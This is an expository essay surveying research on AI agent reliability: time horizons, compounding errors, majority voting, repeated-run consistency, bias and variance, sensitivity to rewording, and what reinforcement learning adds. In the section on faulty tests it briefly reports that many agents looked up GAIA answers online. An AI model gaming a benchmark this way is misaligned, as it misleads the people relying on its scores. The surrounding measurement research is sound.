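| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon that a half-life predicts | 80% horizon reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
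| Claude Mythos Preview | 17 hours | 5.5 hours | 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |

In all three cases the agent is less reliable on shorter tasks than a half-life implies, and for Astra the prediction is more than three times too high.

These figures are very uncertain, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models now solve nearly all of them. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Sources also disagree on the 80% figure for Mythos, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, gives as 4 hours.

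Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its standard curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Mythos, its horizons would be 11 and 6 hours, which are closer together than a half-life allows. As models improve, capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20.

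METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. *Current Limitations of LLMs* puts Mythos's success rate at 99% on four-minute tasks. With a half-life of 17 hours, Mythos would achieve that rate on tasks of about 15 minutes.

On real work, too, success departs from the half-life prediction. It falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but it starts from a lower level. According to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's agents in October 2026 completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant half-life, doubling the length would square the success rate, so the second figure would be about 21%. In March the two figures were 23% and 13%, where squaring would have given 5%. *The Most Important Charts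 in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google.

### Do agents get safer as they go?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to describe how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for the humans who had attempted the tasks. Humans with the same 50% horizon as an AI would therefore do better than it on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

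The revision shortens the estimated horizons at high reliability. With k = 0.6, an agent with a 10-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of about 31 seconds at 99%, compared with nine minutes under a constant risk. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that these 99% horizons, which much useful work depends on, are "deeply uncertain".

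An agent's overall risk of failure can seem to fall as tasks get longer. The agent may become less likely to fail as it settles into a task, but the same pattern can appear when some tasks are harder than others, even if the risk is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. At a length of 10 hours, the agent fails almost all the hard tasks and completes half the easy ones, so it succeeds about 25% of the time overall. At 20 hours, it succeeds about 12.5% of the time. If all tasks had the same constant risk, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing it to about 6%.

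Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could have come from a mixture of tasks with constant risks, or from a mixture of tasks in which the risk rises. No amount of extra data of this kind could distinguish between these explanations.

Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If each task has its own constant risk, two runs of a task will both succeed as often as a single run of a similar task twice as long, so the horizon for two successes in a row should be half the horizon for one. It should be less than half if the risk falls as the agent works, and more than half if the risk rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found that the evidence did not point to a falling risk for any model. For five leading models in the older data, including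 o3 and GPT-5, it pointed to a rising risk. Zhao also cites an analysis in which requiring four successes in a row shortened the horizon by a factor of about 2.4, whereas constant risks would shorten it by a factor of 4.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that runs of the same task are independent, and it disappears in METR's newer data if one uses only the tasks that people were actually timed on. A rising risk could mean that errors accumulate, that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs, or that the agent cannot do some tasks at all. METR reports that on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

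The decline in success with task length is therefore weaker evidence in the dispute between the two views than it first appears. Compounding slips would cause such a decline, but so would a missing ability that longer tasks are more likely to require. To separate these explanations, experimenters need to give a model the same task at different lengths and make sure it can do each step.

### Errors that lead to more errors

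Sinha and colleagues designed a task with those properties. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one of the words, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge because it had the dictionary, and no plan because the experimenters chose each word, so any failure had to come from execution.

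All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error. An average accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though both had the knowledge and arithmetic ability needed for a single step.

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. The growing length of the text could have caused this, or the models could have been reacting to their own mistakes. To separate the two, the experimenters edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased.

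Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training on prediction, because a text with many mistakes is likely to continue with more. In very large models, with over 200 billion weights, the length of the text alone had almost no effect on accuracy, but earlier errors in the text still reduced it. The effect also appeared in more realistic tests of agents. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate is too optimistic in one respect, since an early error can make later ones more likely.

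Qwen3 models that think before answering, by contrast, were as accurate at turn 100 when the whole record of earlier answers was wrong as when it was right. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Thinking also let models do more in one go. The experimenters gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six words. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error every 10,000 steps.

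This is good evidence for the robustness view in one respect, because it shows that a model can fail a longer version of a task it can do without being unable to reason. Shojaee and colleagues had inferred that inability from failures on enlarged puzzles. But the task is too simple to test whether models have all the abilities that real projects require, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

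### Voting and a million steps without an error

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding redundancy. If three independent attempts at a step are each right with probability p, at least two are right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.99, this is 99.97%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 97% but takes three times as many attempts.

The method works only if each attempt is right more often than not and the voting happens at every step. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. If an agent does the whole 100-step job three times, the chance that at least two of the runs are right is about 30%, which is lower than the 37% for a single run.

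Checking the work a second time can also reduce errors. *Current Limitations of LLMs* gives the example of a system that makes a mistake 10% of the time. If a second pass finds 90% of those mistakes, the error rate falls to about 1%, with twice the computation. This works best when checking an answer is at least as easy as producing it.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took redundancy much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading reasoning models had done well at writing out whole solutions for five or six discs, but failed completely as the number grew. At one error per thousand moves,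 the chance of completing 20 discs is effectively zero.

Their system, MAKER, gives every move to a fresh call of the model. The call contains the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the position that results. Since it never sees the earlier history, it has no record of errors to imitate. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where a single wrong answer attracts all the wrong votes, the right answer wins with probability

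1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the system would solve the full puzzle only about 35% of the time. A lead of three leaves about one error per billion moves and raises the chance to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so very long tasks remain practical. If each call had to produce many moves instead of one, the computation needed would rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two attempts would rarely agree on the whole sequence.

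The system also discards some answers before they can count as votes. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model was wrong about 10% of the time when its reply was longer than roughly 700 tokens (fragments of words), compared with about 0.1% for shorter replies. Badly formatted replies were also more likely to be wrong. The first two votes had been wrong together on many more moves than independent errors would produce, and discarding both kinds of reply reduced that number.

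The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. One move took 18 rounds of voting, so a few positions were much harder for the model than others. The method could have failed at a position where the model gave a wrong answer more often than the right one.

The experiment refutes the idea that an LLM's error rate sets a maximum length for the tasks it can take part in, but it is less informative about long tasks in general. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what a step was, and they say they were testing execution, not insight. The position of the discs also contains everything needed for the next move. In METR's typical long task, by contrast, someone debugging a complex system finds new problems with every fix and can understand them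 only in light of what they have already tried. Such a task is hard to divide into small questions that a model can answer without the history, and LLMs' ability to divide it well may be what is in doubt.

Voting also helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, where it only slightly lengthened the tasks models could complete. One likely reason is that the models voted on totals that took many steps to reach, and by then few of the attempts agreed.

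### Does AI research need reliable agents?

Some people think unreliability matters little in AI research, one of the most important uses of AI. Most machine-learning experiments fail anyway, and a few successes account for most of the progress. A failed experiment also does little harm, since researchers can run it in isolation, limit its computing budget and stop it if it goes wrong. On this view, a laboratory can try many ideas at once. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

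Others reply that research is deep as well as wide, since a researcher establishes one result, relies on it to choose the next experiment, and so on. If an agent gets each stage right 80% of the time, it gets four stages in a row right 41% of the time and ten in a row only 11%. An undetected early mistake also does more harm than a single failure, because it leads the researcher to misinterpret everything that follows.

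Both arguments depend on how easily someone can tell a good result from a bad one. With a perfect check, depth is not much of a problem, because an agent that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time can repeat the stages that fail and get through four stages in five attempts on average. A poor check causes problems even for a wide search. If one idea in 100 works, and the check passes it along with 5% of the ideas that don't, about six ideas will pass and only one of them will be good. Reliability therefore matters most where checking is slow or uncertain, for instance when it takes a much larger training run to show whether a result is useful.

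The laboratories' experience supports the first side up to a point. METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So agents can speed up research a great deal without being dependable. But human researchers remained in control and used the models mostly as assistants, so they could catch mistakes before building on them. Whether agents could do the same work alone depends on how well they can judge their own results. METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

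## Are the failures random slips or consistent blind spots?

Suppose the two earlier models, which both average 70%, take a test of 100 tasks. Model A has a 70% chance of solving each task, while Model B always solves the same 70 and never solves the other 30. We can tell them apart by having each model attempt every task 11 times and taking the majority result. A's score rises to 92%, because it seldom fails six or more of the 11 attempts at a task. B's score stays at 70%, because it still fails every attempt at the same 30 tasks.

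Repeated runs can therefore distinguish random slips, like A's, from blind spots, like B's, without anyone having to look inside the model.

Voting can also hide an ability, because it lowers the success rate on tasks that a model solves less than half the time. If a model solves a task in 30% of its runs, a majority vote of 11 is right only 8% of the time, even though there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 11 attempts is right.

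It also takes many runs to show that a model never solves a task. A model with a 10% chance of success will fail three times in a row 73% of the time. After three failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below 63%. Lowering that limit to about 10% takes 30 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 300.

### Running the same task three times

Wilson Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed the records of 22 models that had each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents work with everyday and professional software such as Gmail, Notion and BigQuery, and they took about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. Lee sorted the 2,286 pairs of a model and a task by how often the model had succeeded:

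| Successes in three runs | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 286 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 248 | 10.8% |
| 1 | 267 | 11.7% |
| 0 | 1,485 | 65.0% |

The clearest slips are the failures in the 515 pairs with mixed outcomes, because the model also solved the same task in another run. They account for only 15% of the failed runs. The other 85% come from pairs that failed all three times. Taking a majority vote of the three runs would have made almost no difference (23.4% success, compared with 23.6% for single runs), because it helps on tasks the model solves twice and hurts on tasks it solves once. Using a perfect check to pick the best of the three runs would have raised success to 35%.

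Three failures are weak evidence about any one pair, but the counts across all pairs are more informative. If a model has a chance p of solving a task, it succeeds exactly once in three runs with probability 3p(1 − p)² and never with probability (1 − p)³. The ratio of the two is 3p/(1 − p). Since 267 pairs succeeded once and 1,485 never did, the observed ratio is 0.18. This implies that the pairs that always failed had an average chance of success of at most about 6%, so the model usually solves the task in few of them. More runs would be needed to tell whether nearly every pair had a small chance of success, or most had none and a few had a good one.

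The proportions also vary from model to model. About a quarter of the failed runs of Claude 4.5 Opus, the most successful of the 22 models, were on tasks that it solved at least once, compared with 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least successful. This is partly because a model that rarely succeeds has few chances to produce a mixed result. But Claude was also more consistent. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, Claude failed some runs on 47%, and Gemini on 100%. Lee concludes that making models more capable will not be enough to make them reliable, but in his data the more capable models tended to be more reliable.

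### What a slip looks like

Lee also compared each model's failed and successful runs on the same task. For each task, he listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one being scored. He scored each run by dividing the number of tools it shared with the list by the number that appeared in either the run or the list. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model.

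The difference was undetectable in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end, so most failures didn't begin with one bad choice at the start. As in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues, one error made others more likely. After a call to a tool not on the list, the chance that the next call would also be off the list rose by 22.7 percentage points. In one task, the agent GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its successful run took six steps. In a failed run, it took the same first five steps, then fetched a page in a different format, made 32 more calls to tools not on the list, and stopped without writing the required file.

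Lee argues that drifting away from the usual tools causes the failures, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that slips happen. When one run in a pair succeeded and the other failed, the successful run stayed closer to the usual tools only 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. An agent that is already in trouble may also turn to unusual tools, in which case the trouble would cause the drift. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could produce both the drift and the failure. He estimates that restarting the most-drifted third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%. Running that experiment would test his explanation directly.

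### Has consistency improved along with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps, and 26 airline tasks from the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues. Each model attempted every task five times. Where the developer allowed it, they turned off random word selection, but small differences in hardware arithmetic still made runs diverge. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

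Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Accuracies ranged from 17% to 80%, and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

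These results seem to count against the idea that reliability comes with capability, but the overall score includes whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same amount of computation each time, and an agent can vary in both without ever failing. The part of the score relevant to slips is outcome consistency, which rates constant failure as highly as constant success. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 because it nearly always failed, and the most accurate scored 0.85 because it nearly always succeeded. An agent that succeeded in about half its runs had the lowest score, 0.55. An agent that improves from very poor to very good may have to pass through this inconsistent middle, so its consistency can stay flat or even fall for a while.

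Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never fails is reliable. With any other model, they point out, users can learn to avoid the tasks it always fails, but not its random failures. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also list ways they could be wrong. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would be perfect in about three years. They doubt this will happen, for the reason Karpathy gave in describing his "march of nines".

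An agent could repair many of its slips if it could recognise them. The tracker measures this as the probability that an agent reports more confidence after a randomly chosen success than after a randomly chosen failure. It ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents, describes a study of ten leading agents in which letting them try a task several times did not reliably help, because they often could not tell which attempt had worked. Without an outside check, a slip may therefore be as hard to correct as a blind spot.

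### Failures that come from the test

A faulty test can look like a blind spot. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the job properly will fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

Princeton's team found a similar problem in its own software for running GAIA. The software lacked a component for reading Excel files, so agents had failed every task that included one. The team also found that many agents looked up the answers online, which produces consistent successes that don't show reasoning ability. After the team fixed these faults and updated the models, reliability still lagged behind accuracy.

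Some of the pairs that always failed in Lee's data may have causes of this kind. In others, the agent may have lacked information it needed, as Douglas suggested in 2025. The 85% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of failures that come from blind spots, for models given only three attempts.

### Bias, variance and long reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made a finer measurement, with at least 30 runs for each question. They divided a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how widely its answers scatter around that average. If a model passes a task with probability p, its error can be written as

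1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Dividing the variance by the total gives p, so variance makes up 70% of Model A's error and none of Model B's.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty could have explained this, since hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question that were longer than the median with those that were shorter. Variance made up a markedly larger share of the error in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same.

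The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but on hard questions their bias shrank faster than their variance. The experimenters saw the same pattern when they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they improved faster at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

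These results fit the robustness view well. If larger models lose their blind spots faster than their tendency to slip, slips will make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Averaging answers also reduced slips, as expected from the opening example. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of difficult science problems and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging is rarely practical for an agent acting in the world, which often cannot undo one attempt before making another.

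But variance doesn't prove that a model has an ability. If a model picks at random among four options, exactly half of its error counts as variance on one of the paper's measures, which is based on squared differences. Yet averaging its guesses would never reveal the right answer. Hägele and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the leading models assign a probability to each option. A model that can't tell the options apart could then put 25% on each, and its whole error would count as bias. If it instead put most of the probability on a random option, part of its error would still count as variance.

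Some of the variance also came from the prompt, because the experimenters varied the worked examples before each multiple-choice question. Their figures therefore combine chance with sensitivity to the prompt. They didn't need to separate the two, because they mainly wanted to know whether future AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting incoherently. Judging whether language models lack an ingredient of human-level reasoning does require separating them, since a model that depends on the wording of its prompt may not have understood the problem.

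### Changing the question

A model that has memorised a problem will solve it on every run but may still fail when someone changes the numbers, so repeating the same question cannot reveal this kind of blind spot. Researchers look for it by altering details that should make no difference. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes many such tests, including reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, renaming the characters in a story problem, and renaming the variables in a piece of code. If the score falls, the original score overstated what the model could do.

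Song and colleagues sort failures into three types:

- **Fundamental failures** arise from the design or training of LLMs and affect many kinds of task. One example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A.
- **Application-specific limitations** affect a particular field, such as reasoning about social norms or physics.
- **Robustness issues** are failures that come and go with small changes to the task.

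The types in this classification overlap, so it can't settle how many failures belong to each side of the dispute. For instance, Song and colleagues describe the biases of LLMs as fundamental failures that show up as robustness issues. A model may be unstable because it lacks something, and making it more stable would then require supplying what it lacks. Also, most of the studies in the survey tested models from 2023 to 2025, so a failure that researchers attributed to the design of LLMs may have since disappeared.

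Failures that depend on wording are hard to classify, even in principle, as random slips or consistent blind spots. If a model always solves seven of a problem's ten equivalent wordings and never solves the other three, a tester who repeats one of those three will find a blind spot, while a tester who picks a wording at random each time will find a model that slips 30% of the time. A majority vote across wordings would correct those slips. The robustness view counts these as robustness failures, since robustness includes success under changes of wording. That view then implies that some robustness failures will look like missing abilities when a tester repeats the identical question.

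The best-known test of this type is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which researchers at Apple altered arithmetic word problems written for schoolchildren. In some versions they added an irrelevant detail. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell gives an example in her Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but subtracting the five small kiwis gives 185. Every model Apple tested did substantially worse on problems with such details than on the originals.

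This is good evidence that the models of 2024 did not simply translate each problem into its underlying arithmetic, because a model that did so would have ignored the size of the kiwis. But the same models solved many of the altered problems, so the results show partial ability.

### Making the puzzle bigger

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, gave models four kinds of puzzle, including the Towers of Hanoi, and made them harder by adding discs, checkers, blocks or people to carry across a river. On the easiest puzzles, standard models did as well as reasoning models, and sometimes better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both.

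Random slips can compound until a model's accuracy collapses to zero, which makes them look like a blind spot. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would complete the 1,023 moves of a ten-disc Towers of Hanoi 36% of the time, but it would practically never complete the 32,767 moves needed for 15 discs. Its results on 15 discs would look the same as Model B's on a task it can't do.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply by Alex Lawsen that was mostly the work of the model Claude Opus, raises three further objections. The longest solutions hit limits on how much text a model can produce. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have been marked correct. The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a long puzzle may only require applying a simple rule many times. The comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, such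 as a program that generates the moves, to separate understanding the method from carrying it out.

People would fail many of these puzzles too, since few could write out 1,023 moves by hand without a mistake, but nobody would conclude that they can't reason. A person could, however, use pencil and paper, check the discs' positions and stop to correct errors, so a fair comparison would give the model equivalent help. Meyerson and colleagues' voting system provided such help and completed the 20-disc puzzle. The collapse mainly measured how long a model could carry out a procedure unaided.

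### How newer models handle rewording

In a more recent test of wording, Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword each instruction five ways and compared each agent's accuracy on the rewordings with its accuracy on the originals. The four most accurate agents kept between 84% and 90% of their original accuracy, and the range across all 15 agents was 76% to 96%. The latest models generally did slightly better than older ones. Agents are still sensitive to wording, but far less than the tests of 2024 seemed to suggest.

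Most leading models lost little on the airline tasks, where each instruction allows only a few sensible actions. Several lost much more on GAIA, where an agent that reads a request slightly differently may run an entirely different web search. By contrast, nearly all the models handled failing tools and changed data formats well.

The decline in average accuracy needs an explanation other than chance, because random variation alone would make rewording help an agent as often as it hurt. The agents may have seen the original questions in training, since copies of GAIA are easy to find online. The rewordings may also have been less clear than the originals, in which case a careful person would have done worse on them too. Testing people on both versions would help separate these explanations.

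### Does uneven ability show an unhumanlike mind?

Mitchell concludes from the pattern of failures that any models of the world LLMs may have are not like ours. People who are good at one skill are usually good at similar ones, so a few test questions can reveal a lot about what they understand. LLMs are much less predictable. They may solve advanced mathematics and fail an elementary problem, or answer a question in one wording and not in another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said much the same in 2025, calling it "a very fundamental thing" that these models generalise dramatically worse than people.

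Some of the failures in the survey support her view. Song and colleagues report that LLMs multiplying large numbers often got the first digit of the answer right and the last digit wrong. For a person who understands multiplication, the last digit is the easiest, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Random slips alone would not make the easiest digit harder to get right. The pattern suggests that the models estimated the size of the answer without working through the multiplication.

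A defender of the robustness view can reply that people's answers also shift with wording. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease. Most preferred a certain outcome to a gamble when the experimenters described the results as lives saved, but most preferred the gamble when they described the same results as deaths. Song and colleagues report that LLMs show similar framing effects, and that the order of information and the first number given also influence their answers. They think the models learned these biases partly from human writing.

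The reply shows that sensitivity to wording doesn't prove an ingredient is missing, since people have all the ingredients and are sensitive too. But the two kinds of sensitivity may still differ. In the disease problem, people state a preference, and describing the outcomes as deaths changes what they attend to. The kiwi problem has one right answer, and the size of a kiwi is irrelevant to it. Song and colleagues also report differences of degree, such as old information interfering with memory for newer information far more in LLMs than in people. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to give people and current models the same altered questions.

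Mitchell would welcome such experiments. In an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' unconscious body language. An experimenter discovered this by having people ask the horse questions whose answers they didn't know.

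Even if Mitchell is right that LLMs reason in an unhumanlike way, they may still do everything that human reasoning does, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. Her argument weakens the evidence for the robustness view more than the view itself. Defenders of that view infer from successes on many tests that LLMs have nearly every kind of competence. If success on one problem is only weak evidence of success on a similar one, that inference needs many more tests than it would for a person.

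### How much of the failure comes from slips?

The studies of agents use different scores, but one question makes their results comparable. If an agent fails a task and tries it again from the beginning, how likely is it to succeed? For pass-or-fail tasks this is the same as variance's share of the error, so the answer is 70% for Model A and zero for Model B. The published counts and scores give the following rough figures, after a correction for the small number of runs:

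| Agents | Average success | Success on repeating a failed task |
|---|---|---|
| Lee: all 22 models | 24% | 10% |
| Lee: Gemini 2.5 Flash (least successful) | 3.5% | 3% |
| Lee: Claude 4.5 Opus (most successful) | 43.5% | 16% |
| Princeton: least accurate of 15 agents | 17% | 8% |
| Princeton: most accurate agent | 80% | 23% |
| Princeton: agent with the highest repeat rate | 71% | 31% |

If all failures were slips spread evenly over the tasks, the two columns would match. When most of these agents retry a task they failed, their chance of success is far below their average success rate, so their failures are concentrated on particular tasks. The columns are closest for the weakest agents, but only because those agents rarely succeed on any task.

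This is a problem for the claim that most of an LLM's failures occur on tasks it sometimes gets right. In Lee's data, only 15% of failed runs clearly fit that description. The claim could still be true if "sometimes" includes very rare successes. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of solving it at least once, and none of the studies of agents ran a task that often. Hägele and colleagues used enough runs to measure variance well and found that its share of the error grows as the reasoning gets longer, but part of that variance may come from guessing.

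Tests that change the question don't measure what share of failures are random slips rather than consistent blind spots. They show that a score depends on details that shouldn't matter, but not how often a model that failed would succeed if it tried again or saw another wording.

Consistent failure by one model is also weak evidence that LLMs in general lack something. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three attempts on 92% of the Toolathlon tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so on 43%. So Claude, also an LLM, could solve at least half of the tasks that Gemini consistently failed.

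## Does further training add abilities or make existing ones dependable?

Agents that fail a task usually fail it again when they retry, so training that only made them more reliable at tasks they can already do would leave many tasks unsolved. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve models, but researchers disagree about what models gain from it.

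If RLVR only raises the odds of answers the base model could already give, then pretraining supplied the ingredients of reasoning, and RLVR made their use more reliable. That would fit the robustness view, but it would also mean that RLVR can't supply anything pretraining left out. If RLVR adds abilities, then the base model was missing something, but the gap was not fundamental, because existing methods could fill it. The strongest evidence for the missing-ingredient view would be a skill that the base model never shows and that further training fails to produce.

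### How RLVR works

RLVR repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks each answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It usually ignores the reasoning.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the answers that passed more probable and the others less probable.
4. The adjusted model moves on to other problems.

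GRPO, a widely used version, sets the strength of each adjustment by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

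A model has to succeed sometimes in order to learn, as Douglas told Patel in 2025. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in eight attempts only 15% of the time. Programs that learn Go by playing against themselves don't have this difficulty, since one side wins nearly every game.

### Single-try accuracy and reach

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance per attempt on every problem in a set. After RLVR, it always solves 87% of the problems and never solves the rest. The table gives the share of problems that each version solves at least once:

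| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 87% |
| 8 | 15% | 87% |
| 100 | 87% | 87% |
| 256 | 99% | 87% |

After further training, the model is much more accurate on a single try, but with 100 attempts per problem the base model solves as many, and with 256 it solves more. Researchers therefore compare pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, at large k to find out whether training has extended the range of problems a model can solve at all.

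Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that real models behave much like this example. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

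On a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. In a separate training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26% to 43%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models more efficient at finding correct reasoning that the base model could already produce. Bricken took this as support for his emphasis on nines of reliability.

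They also tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one. This raised the model's success rate at every number of attempts. The network could therefore have learned to solve more problems than it did with RLVR, so its limits came from the training rather than the kind of network.

### Lucky guesses

At large k, a model may reach some right answers by luck. The competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

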